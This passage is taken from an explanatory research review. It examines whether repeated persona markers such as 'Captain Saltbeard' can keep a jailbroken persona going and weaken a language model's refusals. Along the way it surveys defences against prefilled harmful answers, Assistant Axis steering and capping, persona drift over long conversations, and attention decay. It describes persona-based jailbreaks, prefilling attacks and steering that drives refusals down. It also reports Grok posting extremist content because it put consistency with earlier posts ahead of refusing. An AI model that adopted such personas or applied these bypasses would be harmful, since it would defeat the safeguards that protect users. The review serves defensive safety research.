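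2. It adds the assistant's opening tokens to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens.
3. If these contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal to the user and stops the original reply.
4. If not, it throws the copy away and the original reply continues as though nothing had happened.

The other version runs a simple classifier on the model's activations at the inserted tokens to predict whether the reply is harmful, so the model doesn't need to write the extra text.

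To test both versions, Zhang and colleagues gave models the beginnings of long harmful answers, which they had obtained from a deliberately misaligned GPT model. Just 25 tokens of such an answer cut refusals on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10% in undefended models. The next table gives refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens, and "recovery training" is the method that Qi and colleagues proposed:

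| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Inserted tokens, model's own refusal | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Inserted tokens, classifier | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With the inserted tokens, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful ones. The simpler version worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model, because it relies on the model's tendency to refuse. The classifier stayed near 100% across the open models at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous, compared with 6.2% for the simpler version.

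The activations also suggest that the information that a reply is harmful builds up over a long output, even while the model goes on writing it. As replies got longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to tell apart at the inserted tokens, but harder to tell apart at the last ordinary token. If refusal does weaken over a long output, it is probably because the model stops acting on this information rather than because it loses it.

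Any-Depth Alignment describes the reverse of the hypothesized effect. A few tokens that signal the Assistant can bring back refusal hundreds of tokens into a reply, so it is reasonable to ask whether a few tokens that signal a pirate can hold refusal off. But the Assistant's opening tokens got their meaning from a huge number of training examples, while an invented name gets most of its meaning from one conversation. The software also inserts the Assistant tokens from outside, and the text before them came from another model, which may make it easier to abandon than text the model wrote itself.

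The inserted tokens may also work because they mark the start of a new turn, where safety training is strongest. A name in the middle of a reply doesn't mark a new turn. The role itself probably matters too, since Zhang and colleagues found that the single word "assistant" exposed the harmfulness signal far better than a line break did. But they tested what a classifier could read from the activations, not whether the model refused.

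The defence also does not show that several markers have a stronger effect than one. One insertion is enough to trigger a refusal, and the software discards every insertion that doesn't, so insertions never accumulate in the model's context.

In an ordinary chat, however, the assistant's opening tokens come before every reply. When a model has signed 29 replies as "Captain Saltbeard", its context also contains 29 copies of those tokens, and another is added just before reply 30. If the effect of repeating a marker accumulates, the effect of repeating the opening tokens should too, and they favour refusal. This might partly explain why refusals rose over 100 rounds in the conversations that Luz de Araujo and colleagues studied. Forced self-repetition would have a better chance of working in a single very long reply, where the opening tokens appear only once but the marker can appear many times.

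## Where the persona shows in the model's activations

When a model signs a refusal "Captain Saltbeard", the text alone doesn't show how much of the pirate persona remains. Lu and colleagues looked for personas in models' activations instead. Their Assistant Axis is a direction with the default Assistant persona at one end, so a model's position along it indicates how Assistant-like it currently is. If forced self-repetition makes a jailbroken persona last longer, a model that has to repeat a persona marker should stay away from the Assistant end for longer than one playing the same persona without a marker.

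### Building the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues built the axis separately for three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers drew up 275 roles, including consultant, pirate and ghost, with five system prompts for each.
2. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role.
3. A second model judged how fully each response played the role. For the axis, the researchers kept only responses that stayed fully in character.
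4. They averaged the model's activations over all the tokens in a role's remaining responses to get a vector for that role.
5. They collected another 1,200 responses from the model as itself and averaged those in the same way.

The axis is the difference between the default average and the mean of the role vectors:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar{h}_r$$

Here $R$ is the set of roles and $\bar{h}_r$ is the vector for role $r$. A new reply's projection onto the axis is the dot product of the reply's average activation and $v$, scaled to length 1. A higher projection means a more Assistant-like reply.

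The subtraction would give some direction even if the Assistant had no special place among a model's characters. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, gives better evidence that the Assistant has one. The main direction among the role vectors ran from characters like bards and ghosts to ones like reviewers and consultants. It was nearly the same in all three models and closely aligned with $v$. The default Assistant lay about 3% of the way from one end of this direction, but much nearer the middle on the next nine.

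The axis also seems to come mostly from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues pushed base models toward the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants.

An independent replication suggests the measurement is reliable, at least in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their version had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one (1 means the same direction), about the same as the 0.969 between two of their own runs.

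On this measure, "pirate" was one of the five roles least similar to the default Assistant in Qwen, along with "poet" and "comedian". Captain Saltbeard would therefore start far from the Assistant, even though the persona is harmless.

### How position relates to harm

To test the link with harm, Lu and colleagues gave models 1,100 combinations of a persona-based jailbreak and a harmful question. Depending on the model, 65.3% to 88.5% of the answers were harmful. Without the jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to the same kind of question 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

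Steering the models toward the Assistant end made harmful answers much rarer. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often the model still answered but changed its advice, for example suggesting a boycott instead of sabotage. Steering away from the Assistant end made the jailbreaks slightly more successful.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model a role and an unrelated question, recorded where its answer fell on the axis, and then asked a harmful question. They did this for 2,750 combinations of role and opening question, and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. First answers near that end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

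A correlation of that size means position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Chance explains little of the rest, because each harm rate is an average over 440 questions. The correlation doesn't prove that position causes harm, since the role prompt could have affected both. The steering results are better evidence of causation.

### Angels and demons

Much of the remaining variation comes from the character itself. Lu and colleagues found that an angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. This is possible because the axis is only one of the activations' thousands of dimensions.

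Suppose a model had just two dimensions, one for distance from the Assistant and one for malice. The Assistant could sit at (0, 0), the angel at (5, −3) and the demon at (5, 3). Measuring along the axis alone cannot distinguish the two characters, because both are 5 units from the Assistant along it, even though they are 6 units apart in malice. Lu and colleagues suggest that leaving the Assistant persona makes harmful traits possible, and that which traits appear depends on the new character.

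Other studies have found directions that could serve as the malice dimension. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, built separate axes for deception and sycophancy by prompting for contrasting personas. The main direction of variation cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), successful persona-based jailbreaks strongly activated an "evil" direction in a model that had been fine-tuned to be evil, while failed direct requests left that direction near its normal level. This comparison averages over the responses, so the activation could come from writing a harmful answer, whatever persona the model has.

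Zhong and Li measured the angles between such directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared an Assistant Axis, a refusal direction and a "compliant persona" direction, which they got by instructing the models to be compliant or not. These are the cosine similarities:

| Pair of directions | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant persona and refusal | −0.180 | −0.279 |
| Compliant persona and Assistant Axis | +0.100 | +0.127 |
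| Refusal and Assistant Axis | −0.118 | −0.060 |

A cosine of 0 means that two directions are at right angles, so all three are largely separate. The compliant direction points very slightly toward the Assistant. A model could therefore become more willing to answer harmful requests while barely moving along the axis.

Adding the compliant direction to Llama cut its refusals from 97.4% to 1.6%. When Zhong and Li then removed that direction later in the same layer, refusals returned to 96.8%, while removing a random direction a little deeper in the network had no effect. More than half of the steered model's answers were incoherent, so far fewer harmful answers were usable than the drop in refusals suggests.

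Angels and demons also differ in behaviour. Berczi and colleagues included a Curie persona as a harmless control, and models could adopt it deeply with almost none of the shift toward harm that the Voldemort persona could cause.

Role-play may not remove the Assistant. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma 3 4B as the Assistant, as four role-play personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and as a story writer. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and all four personas. Most of the features tied to the Assistant's traits and identity were nearly absent when the model wrote stories. The main results held in Llama 3.1 8B.

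On this evidence, a role-play persona is partly an addition to the Assistant, which would help explain how a model can refuse in a pirate's voice. However, all four personas were harmless and the responses were only 50 tokens long.

Testing the hypothesis therefore requires measuring refusal as well as distance from the Assistant, since a marker could affect one without affecting the other.

### Does a persona have momentum?

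The hypothesis requires a persona to have some momentum, so that a reply far from the Assistant makes the next one more likely to be far away too. In its simplest form, this is

$$p_t = \lambda \, p_{t-1} + f(u_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $p_t$ is how far reply $t$ is from the Assistant's usual position, $f(u_t)$ is the effect of the user's latest message, and $\varepsilon_t$ is everything else. The momentum is $\lambda$. If it is 0.9, then 59% of a displacement is left after five more replies. If it is 0.3, only 0.2% is left.

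Lu and colleagues did not estimate $\lambda$, but they compared the latest message with the previous position. They had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The models stayed close to the Assistant in the coding and writing conversations but drifted away from it in the other two.

The researchers then converted 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They used the embeddings to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis and how much that position would differ from the previous reply's. $R^2$, the share of variation that a prediction accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the change. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model's position depends more on the latest message than on its previous position.

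The effects of different kinds of message fit this conclusion. Practical how-to questions, technical questions and requests for edits kept models near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on itself, and requests for a particular author's voice moved them away. A question about a wine stain is a practical how-to question, so it should move Captain Saltbeard back toward ordinary assistant prose.

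This result counts against strong momentum. If $\lambda$ were close to 1, each message would add a small amount to a large running total. Messages would then predict the *change* in position better than the position itself, which is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues provide some indirect support, having found that in real conversations models often answered about as well without the full history, partly because many follow-up messages contain enough instruction to be answered on their own.

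But the two values of $R^2$ can't rule out moderate momentum, because users tend to stay on one topic. If every message in a conversation has the same effect $f$, the position settles at $f/(1-\lambda)$. The latest message then predicts the position well whether $\lambda$ is 0 or 0.8. The $R^2$ may also be high partly because the latest message shows whether the conversation is emotional or about code.

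The low figure for change is what one would expect even with no momentum. Suppose messages account for a share $R^2$ of the variation in position, the effects of successive messages have correlation $\rho$, and the rest is independent noise. The share of variation in the *change* that the latest message accounts for is then

$$R^2_{\Delta} = \frac{R^2(1-\rho)^2}{2(1-\rho R^2)}$$

With $R^2 = 0.65$, this is 0.33 if successive messages are unrelated and 0.10 if their correlation $\rho$ is about 0.56, which is quite plausible within a single conversation.

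Another problem is that user messages depend on the conversation so far, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. If a theatrical reply leads the user to write a theatrical message, the regression attributes to the message an effect that began with the reply. The persona would then persist partly because of the user's messages. The conversations also had no assigned persona or required marker, so the regression cannot show whether thirty copies of a name would raise $\lambda$.

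Replaying the same user messages with different model replies is one way around the dependence on users. Li and colleagues did this for coding, maths and similar tasks. In Qwen3-14B, they found that changes to earlier replies that affected the outcome also left measurable traces in the model's later internal states. The traces differed between tasks, but the same method could estimate how much a model's own replies contribute to its position on the Assistant Axis.

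### A jailbroken persona that faded

Lu and colleagues also followed one jailbroken persona turn by turn. They instructed Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the model's projection started far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, because the model had to invent a life story. Ordinary requests for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back.

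After enough of these explanations, the projection returned to the Assistant's normal range. Qwen, which had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, then refused the next one in half of the repeated runs. A few harmless questions had largely undone the jailbreak, even though the instruction and all the in-character replies remained in the context.

This is only one conversation, but it is the most direct evidence here on how long a jailbroken persona lasts. It suggests that the persona does not persist strongly when the subject changes. The persona may still have had some tendency to persist, because the return took several questions and the model kept complying half the time. The researchers did not test whether a marker in each reply would have slowed the return.

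Danilov and colleagues saw a persona-like state build up over several turns. In a small pilot, another model played the user in ten-turn conversations, 12 of which began with emotional messages and 12 with neutral ones. The researchers tracked a feature that is active when the model speaks as a character and inactive when it speaks as the Assistant. In the emotional conversations, Llama's feature started at zero, reached its usual role-play level by the fourth turn, and levelled off. Gemma's was high from the first turn. The feature stayed negligible in the neutral conversations.

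Llama's rise looks more like accumulation than anything in the regression by Lu and colleagues. However, the simulated user was told to keep up the emotional tone and could respond to Llama's replies, so the rise may have come from the user's messages. The rise also stopped after four turns, whereas the hypothesis requires refusals to keep weakening over a long output. In three of the conversations, Llama repeated safety refusals even though the feature was active.

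### Activation capping

If distance from the Assistant contributes to harm, keeping a model close to the Assistant should reduce it. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which changes a model's activations only when they fall below a chosen point on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau, \, 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one token, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the projection, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Suppose $\tau$ is 10. If the projection is 4, the minimum is −6, so the formula adds $6v$ and raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 13, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

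Despite its name, the method sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) adapts it to stop models from exploiting flaws in how their work is scored, and uses the clearer term "floor". Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds the same amount at every token, including tokens where the model is already behaving like the Assistant.

Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the projections from the responses they used to build the axis. Harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. With a 60% reduction, a jailbreak that worked 80% of the time would still work about 32% of the time. The true benefit may be somewhat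 smaller, because the researchers chose the best settings using the same tests.

In the conversation about insider trading, the capped Qwen still played the broker, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. A capped model might likewise keep writing a persona marker even though the jailbreak no longer worked. Because the cap applies at every token, no number of markers could push the capped layers below $\tau$. If repeated markers still weakened refusal in a capped model, they would probably be acting through another direction, such as Zhong and Li's compliant persona.

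Yoo and colleagues tested steering, but not capping, on Qwen 3 32B with a role-play jailbreak whose many instructions include labeling the character's replies. Across nine languages, steering toward the Assistant reduced the share of harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. Steering along the axis can therefore counteract a jailbreak that includes such a label. But each test had only one reply, and the researchers did not try the jailbreak without the label.

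They also found a problem with using one cap for every language. They extracted an axis in each of 31 languages, and similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. English was the only language in which the model's default state was above the English threshold. In the other 30, the cap would alter the model even when it was behaving normally, and Lu and colleagues' capability tests do not measure how that would affect its performance. No human checked the translations, so translation errors may explain some of the differences between languages.

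The axis may also look different in other kinds of model. Lu and colleagues studied three open models of moderate size, and none reasoned before answering, because the researchers had turned off Qwen's reasoning mode. Some newer models also resist personas more strongly. When Berczi and colleagues assigned personas by system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35 out of 1 for depth of adoption, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. In a model like Haiku, there might be hardly any persona for a marker to preserve.

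## What happens to personas over long conversations

A persona marker can prolong a persona only if the persona would otherwise fade, so the baseline for forced self-repetition is how quickly personas fade without a marker. Experiments on long conversations seem to conflict on this. Assigned characters faded in one study and held steady in another, and in a third the Assistant persona shifted.

### A hundred rounds in character

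In the experiment closest to a long role-play, by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, fictional characters faded over more than 100 rounds. The seven models ranged from Gemma 3 4B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the eight characters included Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. A system prompt, which remained at the top of the context throughout, described the character and told the model to stay in character. Each model also held the same conversations with no character assigned.

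The conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT logs. Some were interviews about the character's childhood, values and fears. The others consisted of ordinary requests from real users, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers fixed the questions in advance, so any persistence of the persona had to come from the model and its context, not from the user's reactions.

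Testing a model in the middle of a conversation could change how the conversation continues. The researchers avoided this by cutting each finished dialogue of $t$ rounds at $n = 10$ points:

$$k_i = \left\lfloor \frac{i\,t}{n-1} \right\rfloor, \quad i = 0, 1, \dots, n-1$$

In a dialogue of 102 rounds, the cuts come after 0, 11, 22, 34, 45, 56, 68, 79, 90 and 102 rounds. At each cut, the researchers asked each test question as if it were the user's next message, and kept the answers out of all later contexts.

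A judge model also rated the replies within the dialogues on the character's knowledge and style, and on whether the model avoided mentioning that it was an AI. In the task dialogues, the ratings had dropped significantly by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they were significantly below their starting level only in the last rounds. Every dialogue fit easily within the context window, so the drops were not caused by exceeding it.

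The interviews had an advantage on these ratings, because it is easier to sound like a vampire when describing a childhood than when giving a recipe. The test questions were the same after both kinds of dialogue, so they allow a fairer comparison. On a personality questionnaire, models stayed further from their default traits after interviews than after tasks. But their answers about the character's life and expertise got worse after both, with no significant difference between them.

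Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used a tool that finds sets of words distinguishing one group of texts from another. With no dialogue history, Gemini's answers as Gaston stood out for words like "Magnificent", while its default answers, given without a persona, stood out for phrases like "As an AI". As the dialogues grew, the persona's patterns became rarer and the default ones more common. After the full dialogue, they found 41.27% fewer distinctive patterns than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.50% to 45.73%).

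One of Gaston's patterns was the pair "Gaston" and "fights". His description in the system prompt includes the catchphrase "No one fights like Gaston", so this pair is close to a persona marker. Patterns like this declined as a group, although they should have held up well if using a catchphrase made it self-sustaining. However, the study gives no separate count for the catchphrase, and the model didn't have to use it.

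### More character and more refusals

With no dialogue history, models playing a character were more likely to answer unsafe requests than the same models with no character. They also refused harmless requests more often. As the dialogues grew longer, the models playing a character refused more of the unsafe requests, and by the end their refusal rate had reached or passed that of the models with no character. The final rate was higher after interviews than after tasks.

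The interviews are the closest natural comparison to forced self-repetition, because the model restated who it was a hundred times in its own words and all of those restatements stayed in its context. The models kept more of the character after interviews than after tasks, but they also refused more, so keeping the character was not enough to weaken refusal.

It is unclear why interviews had this effect. After 102 rounds of interview, Gemma 3 27B refused to tell the user what kind of drug crack is and called itself "a safe and helpful AI assistant", though it was playing Lestat. After 102 rounds of tasks, it explained the drug's effects and dangers. Perhaps the question fitted in among a hundred requests for information but seemed out of place in an interview.

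After interviews, the models also refused harmless requests more often, so they may have become more reluctant in general. For example, Gemma 3 27B, playing the witch Mary Sibley, answered a question about staging a massacre for a television show when there was no conversation history, but refused it after an interview. After tasks, however, the models refused harmless requests less often and unsafe ones more often, so they became better at telling the two apart.

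The refusal rate can also rise without the answers becoming safer, because the judge counted only explicit refusals and scored evasive answers in character as compliance. When a user asked how to "snipe" a local politician, Gemma 3 4B, playing Michael Scott, the manager from *The Office*, talked about exposing how out of touch the politician was. If the model starts refusing such requests explicitly as the persona fades, the refusal rate rises even though the earlier answers were harmless.

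The results apply only partly to jailbroken personas. Some of the characters were villains, but none had instructions to answer harmful requests. The system prompt was always present, and no rule forced the models to repeat a marker. The histories contained no harmful answers, because each unsafe request came at the end of a prefix. Larger models lost less of the character, so personas may fade more slowly in current models.

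### Characters that held steady

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that personas hardly faded. They turned 40 short stories and scripts into simulated worlds, stopped each plot a little past the middle, and had six 2026 models play the characters from there. At five points they interviewed each character about its knowledge, relationships and traits, in a separate copy of the context so that the interview did not affect the story. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the median trend was flat for all six models.

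The difference probably comes from where the character description was. In *ANIMASK*, the software put the full description into every prompt after the record of earlier events, so the description never got further from the new text as the story grew. In the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, the description stayed at the top while up to 110,000 tokens of dialogue accumulated below it. The *ANIMASK* stories were also shorter, with a median of 18 rounds, although a round could contain a dozen actions.

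Zhang and colleagues also ran the stories with GPT-5.5 without character descriptions. The model had only the character's name, location and memories, and had to infer the rest from the story so far. It often did this well, with a median trait score of 90. But average trait scores fell by 13 points between the first interview and the last, whereas with descriptions they ended within 5 points of where they had started. A fifth of the characters without descriptions ended below 60, compared with one in a hundred when the same model had descriptions.

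If a model's own in-character replies were enough to sustain a persona, the scores should have risen or at least held steady, because the transcript contained everything the character had said and done and got longer with every round. However, the early replies were guesses about the character, so the character may have drifted from its original description instead of fading into the model's default persona.

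The stories included a mild kind of forced self-repetition. Whenever a model described an action, the prompt required it to write in the third person with the character's name as the subject, as in "Ferrow gives one thin nod". GPT-5.5 therefore kept writing its own character's name, but the character's traits still declined without a description. Every replay had this rule, so the replays don't show whether the traits would have declined faster without it.

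A persona can also stay consistent in interviews without controlling what the model does. Zhang and colleagues examined 2,824 decisions by characters that had passed the interviews, and compared each with the same model's choice when they removed the character description at that point. In about three quarters of cases, the character would also have accepted the choice the model made without the description.

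The characters fell short of their descriptions most often when the description called for force, threats, theft or deception. In those cases they chose something milder 20% of the time, compared with at most 3% when the description called for giving way, waiting or pressing on by ordinary means. One character, Isolde Varne, affirmed in every interview that she stood above moral restraint, but when it was time to use force, she made the same cautious choice as the model did without her description. Across characters, trait scores did not predict how often the description changed a decision.

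Characters crossed the line in 80% of the cases that called for it when the model had the description, and in 66% when it didn't. The description's true effect may be larger, because in the 66% condition the model was still reading a history written with the description in place. These were fictional acts, though, and a model that lets a character steal in a story may still refuse to help a user steal.

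### When the Assistant persona drifts

In the results so far, models fall back to the Assistant. *ContextEcho* examines whether this default is itself stable. It takes a real coding session in which a Claude model worked through 1,242 user turns, shows 23 models the text leading up to 12 points in the session, and then asks them questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model scores the answers from 0 to 3, where 3 means the model answered in the cautious, impersonal manner of its training, for example by saying that it had no preferences.

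As a control, the models answered the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{score after filler} - \text{score after real session}$$

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. The filler was as long as the real session, so length alone cannot explain these gaps.

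The drift did not build up gradually over the session. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after the agent's first step, and Sonnet 4.6 went from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. In a larger test of 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first measurement and then declined slightly. Coding software often replaces a long history with a summary to save space, but this made almost no difference across 169 replacements.

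All 23 models read a transcript that Claude had written, so they also weren't picking up habits from their own replies. In a follow-up test, shuffled passages and unrelated sessions shifted the answers about as much as the original session did. The shift apparently depended on the kind of text. A few steps of informal, confident technical work may be enough to make a model answer like an opinionated colleague.

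The size of the drift is uncertain because it depends on the judge model. Over the 57 sessions, five judges gave average gaps from −0.12 to +0.17. The gap also varies widely among models from 2026, with 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.01 for GPT-6. The shift is milder than "persona drift" might suggest. Questions like "Who are you?" barely changed the scores, and the researchers did not test whether the models became more willing to help with harmful requests. The drift may not be movement along the Assistant Axis, since pushing Qwen 3 32B back toward the Assistant end did not restore its scores.

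The short exchange, about 78 tokens with an identity reminder and a formatting example, did restore them. On Claude Sonnet 5, it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91. Exchanges with the same structure but unrelated content reached only 1.90 to 2.16, so the content mattered, unlike in the tests of strict output formats. But the reminder nearly states the answer to the test questions, so a model that has just read that it has no preferences can deny having a favourite language without any deeper change of persona.

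In Sonnet 4.5, one exchange kept the scores at the maximum for at least 20 more turns, and in Sonnet 5 the scores were still near the maximum around 100 messages later. Repeating the exchange every 30 messages made little difference. If a persona marker works similarly, one clear statement might have most of the effect of thirty.

### Patterns that sustain themselves

Some patterns seem to sustain themselves over many turns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They were looking for attractors, which are states that a system tends to settle into from different starting points. To find them, they turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared where the debates ended.

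When two copies of the same model debated, the replies started out similar across models and then moved toward an endpoint region typical of that model. Ko and Geiping measured how separate these regions were by dividing the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbour by the spread of the model's own endpoints. Every model scored above 1, which they took as evidence of separation. But the score has to be above 1, because it is equal to

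$$S(A) = 1 + \frac{W(B) + \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{W(A)}$$

where $W$ is the spread of a model's endpoints, $\mu$ is their average, and $B$ is the nearest neighbour. Two identical regions would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Better evidence comes from repeated runs of some of the debates, which ended in similar places each time.

These attractors differ from a user-assigned persona. The models still ended up in separate regions when they had no side to defend, so what lasted was mostly their own manner of speaking. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, often commented on the conversation itself. The assigned sides were less stable. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral positions whichever side they had to argue, although Grok 4.1 held on to a strong position. This drift resembles the fading of fictional characters more than the persistence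 that would support the hypothesis.

Ko and Geiping summarize a more dramatic attractor from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4. When two copies talked freely, more than 90% of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude, and finally to symbols and a tiny vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly amplified the other's tendencies. For example, a trait that grew 10% stronger every turn would be 6.7 times as strong after 20 turns.

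This kind of amplification needs both speakers to take part. A user who asks Captain Saltbeard about a wine stain does not reply with stronger pirate talk, but a user who plays along would make amplification more likely. Amplification isn't inevitable even between models. When Ko and Geiping let models discuss a topic without assigned sides, the models' opinions settled at a steady level instead of growing ever more extreme.

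A looser parallel comes from a deployed agent that played Pokémon with its past actions stored in its context, described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models. Breunig (2025), in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, quotes the report's finding that the agent tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans once the context had grown well past 100,000 tokens. This fits the idea that a long record of behaviour encourages more of the same.

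But agents can also repeat themselves because they can no longer see their earlier steps. *DeLoop* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B fell into loops in 29.0% of tasks when it could see its full history. The rate rose to 57.3% when the software replaced older steps with a rolling summary, and to 65.3% when it cut them off. An agent that no longer sees a failed attempt may try it again. Repeated behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that earlier copies caused it.

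The failure of xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025 is more relevant to refusal. After Grok posted antisemitic and extremist content on X, xAI blamed instructions that included matching the tone and context of a user's post. According to its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, these instructions made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already introduced into a thread. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025) quotes the company as adding that Grok prioritized consistency with earlier posts over refusing. If xAI is right, text in the context can override refusal in a deployed system. But the text came mostly from users, and Grok was explicitly instructed to match it, whereas a signature requirement includes no such instruction.

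### What counts as the starting persona

These studies seem to conflict largely because they differ in what they count as the starting persona and in what keeps that persona present in the conversation.

| Study | Starting persona | Source of the persona | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Fictional character | Description at the top of the context | Faded toward the default |
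| Zhang and colleagues, with descriptions | Story character | Description in every new prompt | Held steady |
| Zhang and colleagues, without descriptions | Story character | Inferred from the transcript | Traits became less accurate |
| *ContextEcho* | Assistant | Training | Shifted early, then levelled off |
| Ko and Geiping | Side in a debate | Instruction at the top of the context | Often softened, while the model's own manner lasted |

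A model can return to its default by one measure while drifting from it by another, because studies define "default" differently. Luz de Araujo and colleagues compared each character with the same model after the same kind of dialogue without a character. If a hundred rounds of conversation had also made that model more informal, the comparison would not show it. *ContextEcho* measures this kind of change by comparing a model after real text with the same model after filler. A character could therefore fade into an Assistant that has also become more opinionated.

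In both studies, the recent text seems to have had more influence than the starting persona. A hundred practical requests made Gaston write more like an ordinary assistant, and a coding session made the Assistant act more like a colleague. The description in *ANIMASK* kept its influence because it was part of the recent text in every prompt.

A jailbroken persona is an assigned character, so its closest match is the first row of the table. If the user describes the persona only once, at the start, it should fade in the same way. A repeated marker would stay recent, as the descriptions in *ANIMASK* did. But those descriptions covered the character's values, habits, relationships and goals, while a signature like "Captain Saltbeard" contains only a name.

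## Reminders, self-repetition and the experiment that would separate them

If a persona marker works only as a reminder, a model with one copy in its context should stay in character about as well as a model with thirty. If the marker is also self-reinforcing, the earlier copies should help too. No published study appears to have compared one copy with many. Several studies have tested reminders, partly because of a theory about why models stop following their instructions.

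### Attention decay

The theory is that a growing dialogue dilutes the original instruction. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. The researchers then went back to each round, replaced the incoming message with a test question, and used a short program to check whether the answer followed the system prompt. Across 200 conversations, the model gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow the other copy's.

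They also measured the share of attention that goes to the system prompt:

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{t,i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the system prompt, and $a_{t,i}$ is the attention weight that a head at token $t$ gives to token $i$. Attention decay is a fall in $\pi$ over the course of a conversation. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10% of it at token 1,000 and 1% at token 10,000.

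Instead, the share stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next, after the other speaker had added a message. Li and colleagues illustrate this pattern with one head in the smaller LLaMA2-7B. They explain it with a simplified model in which a reply only recombines information already in the context, while a user's message can add new information.

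This matters for a persona marker in a single very long reply, where no new user message arrives. If attention to the persona instruction holds steady throughout the reply, the marker has less fading to prevent.

The measurements show only that attention decay and drift happen together. Raising the attention directly is a better test of cause and effect. Li and colleagues did this with split-softmax, which replaces the system prompt's share of attention, $\pi$, with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. LLaMA2-chat-70B then followed its system prompt more reliably, although stronger settings lowered its accuracy on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages also helped, and in later rounds it worked better than split-softmax.

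Later work supports the idea that attention matters. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) adds a constant to the attention scores of instruction tokens. This method matched or beat the alternatives across 15 tasks. If the boost is too large, the model neglects other context it needs.

### Reminders that leave no copies behind

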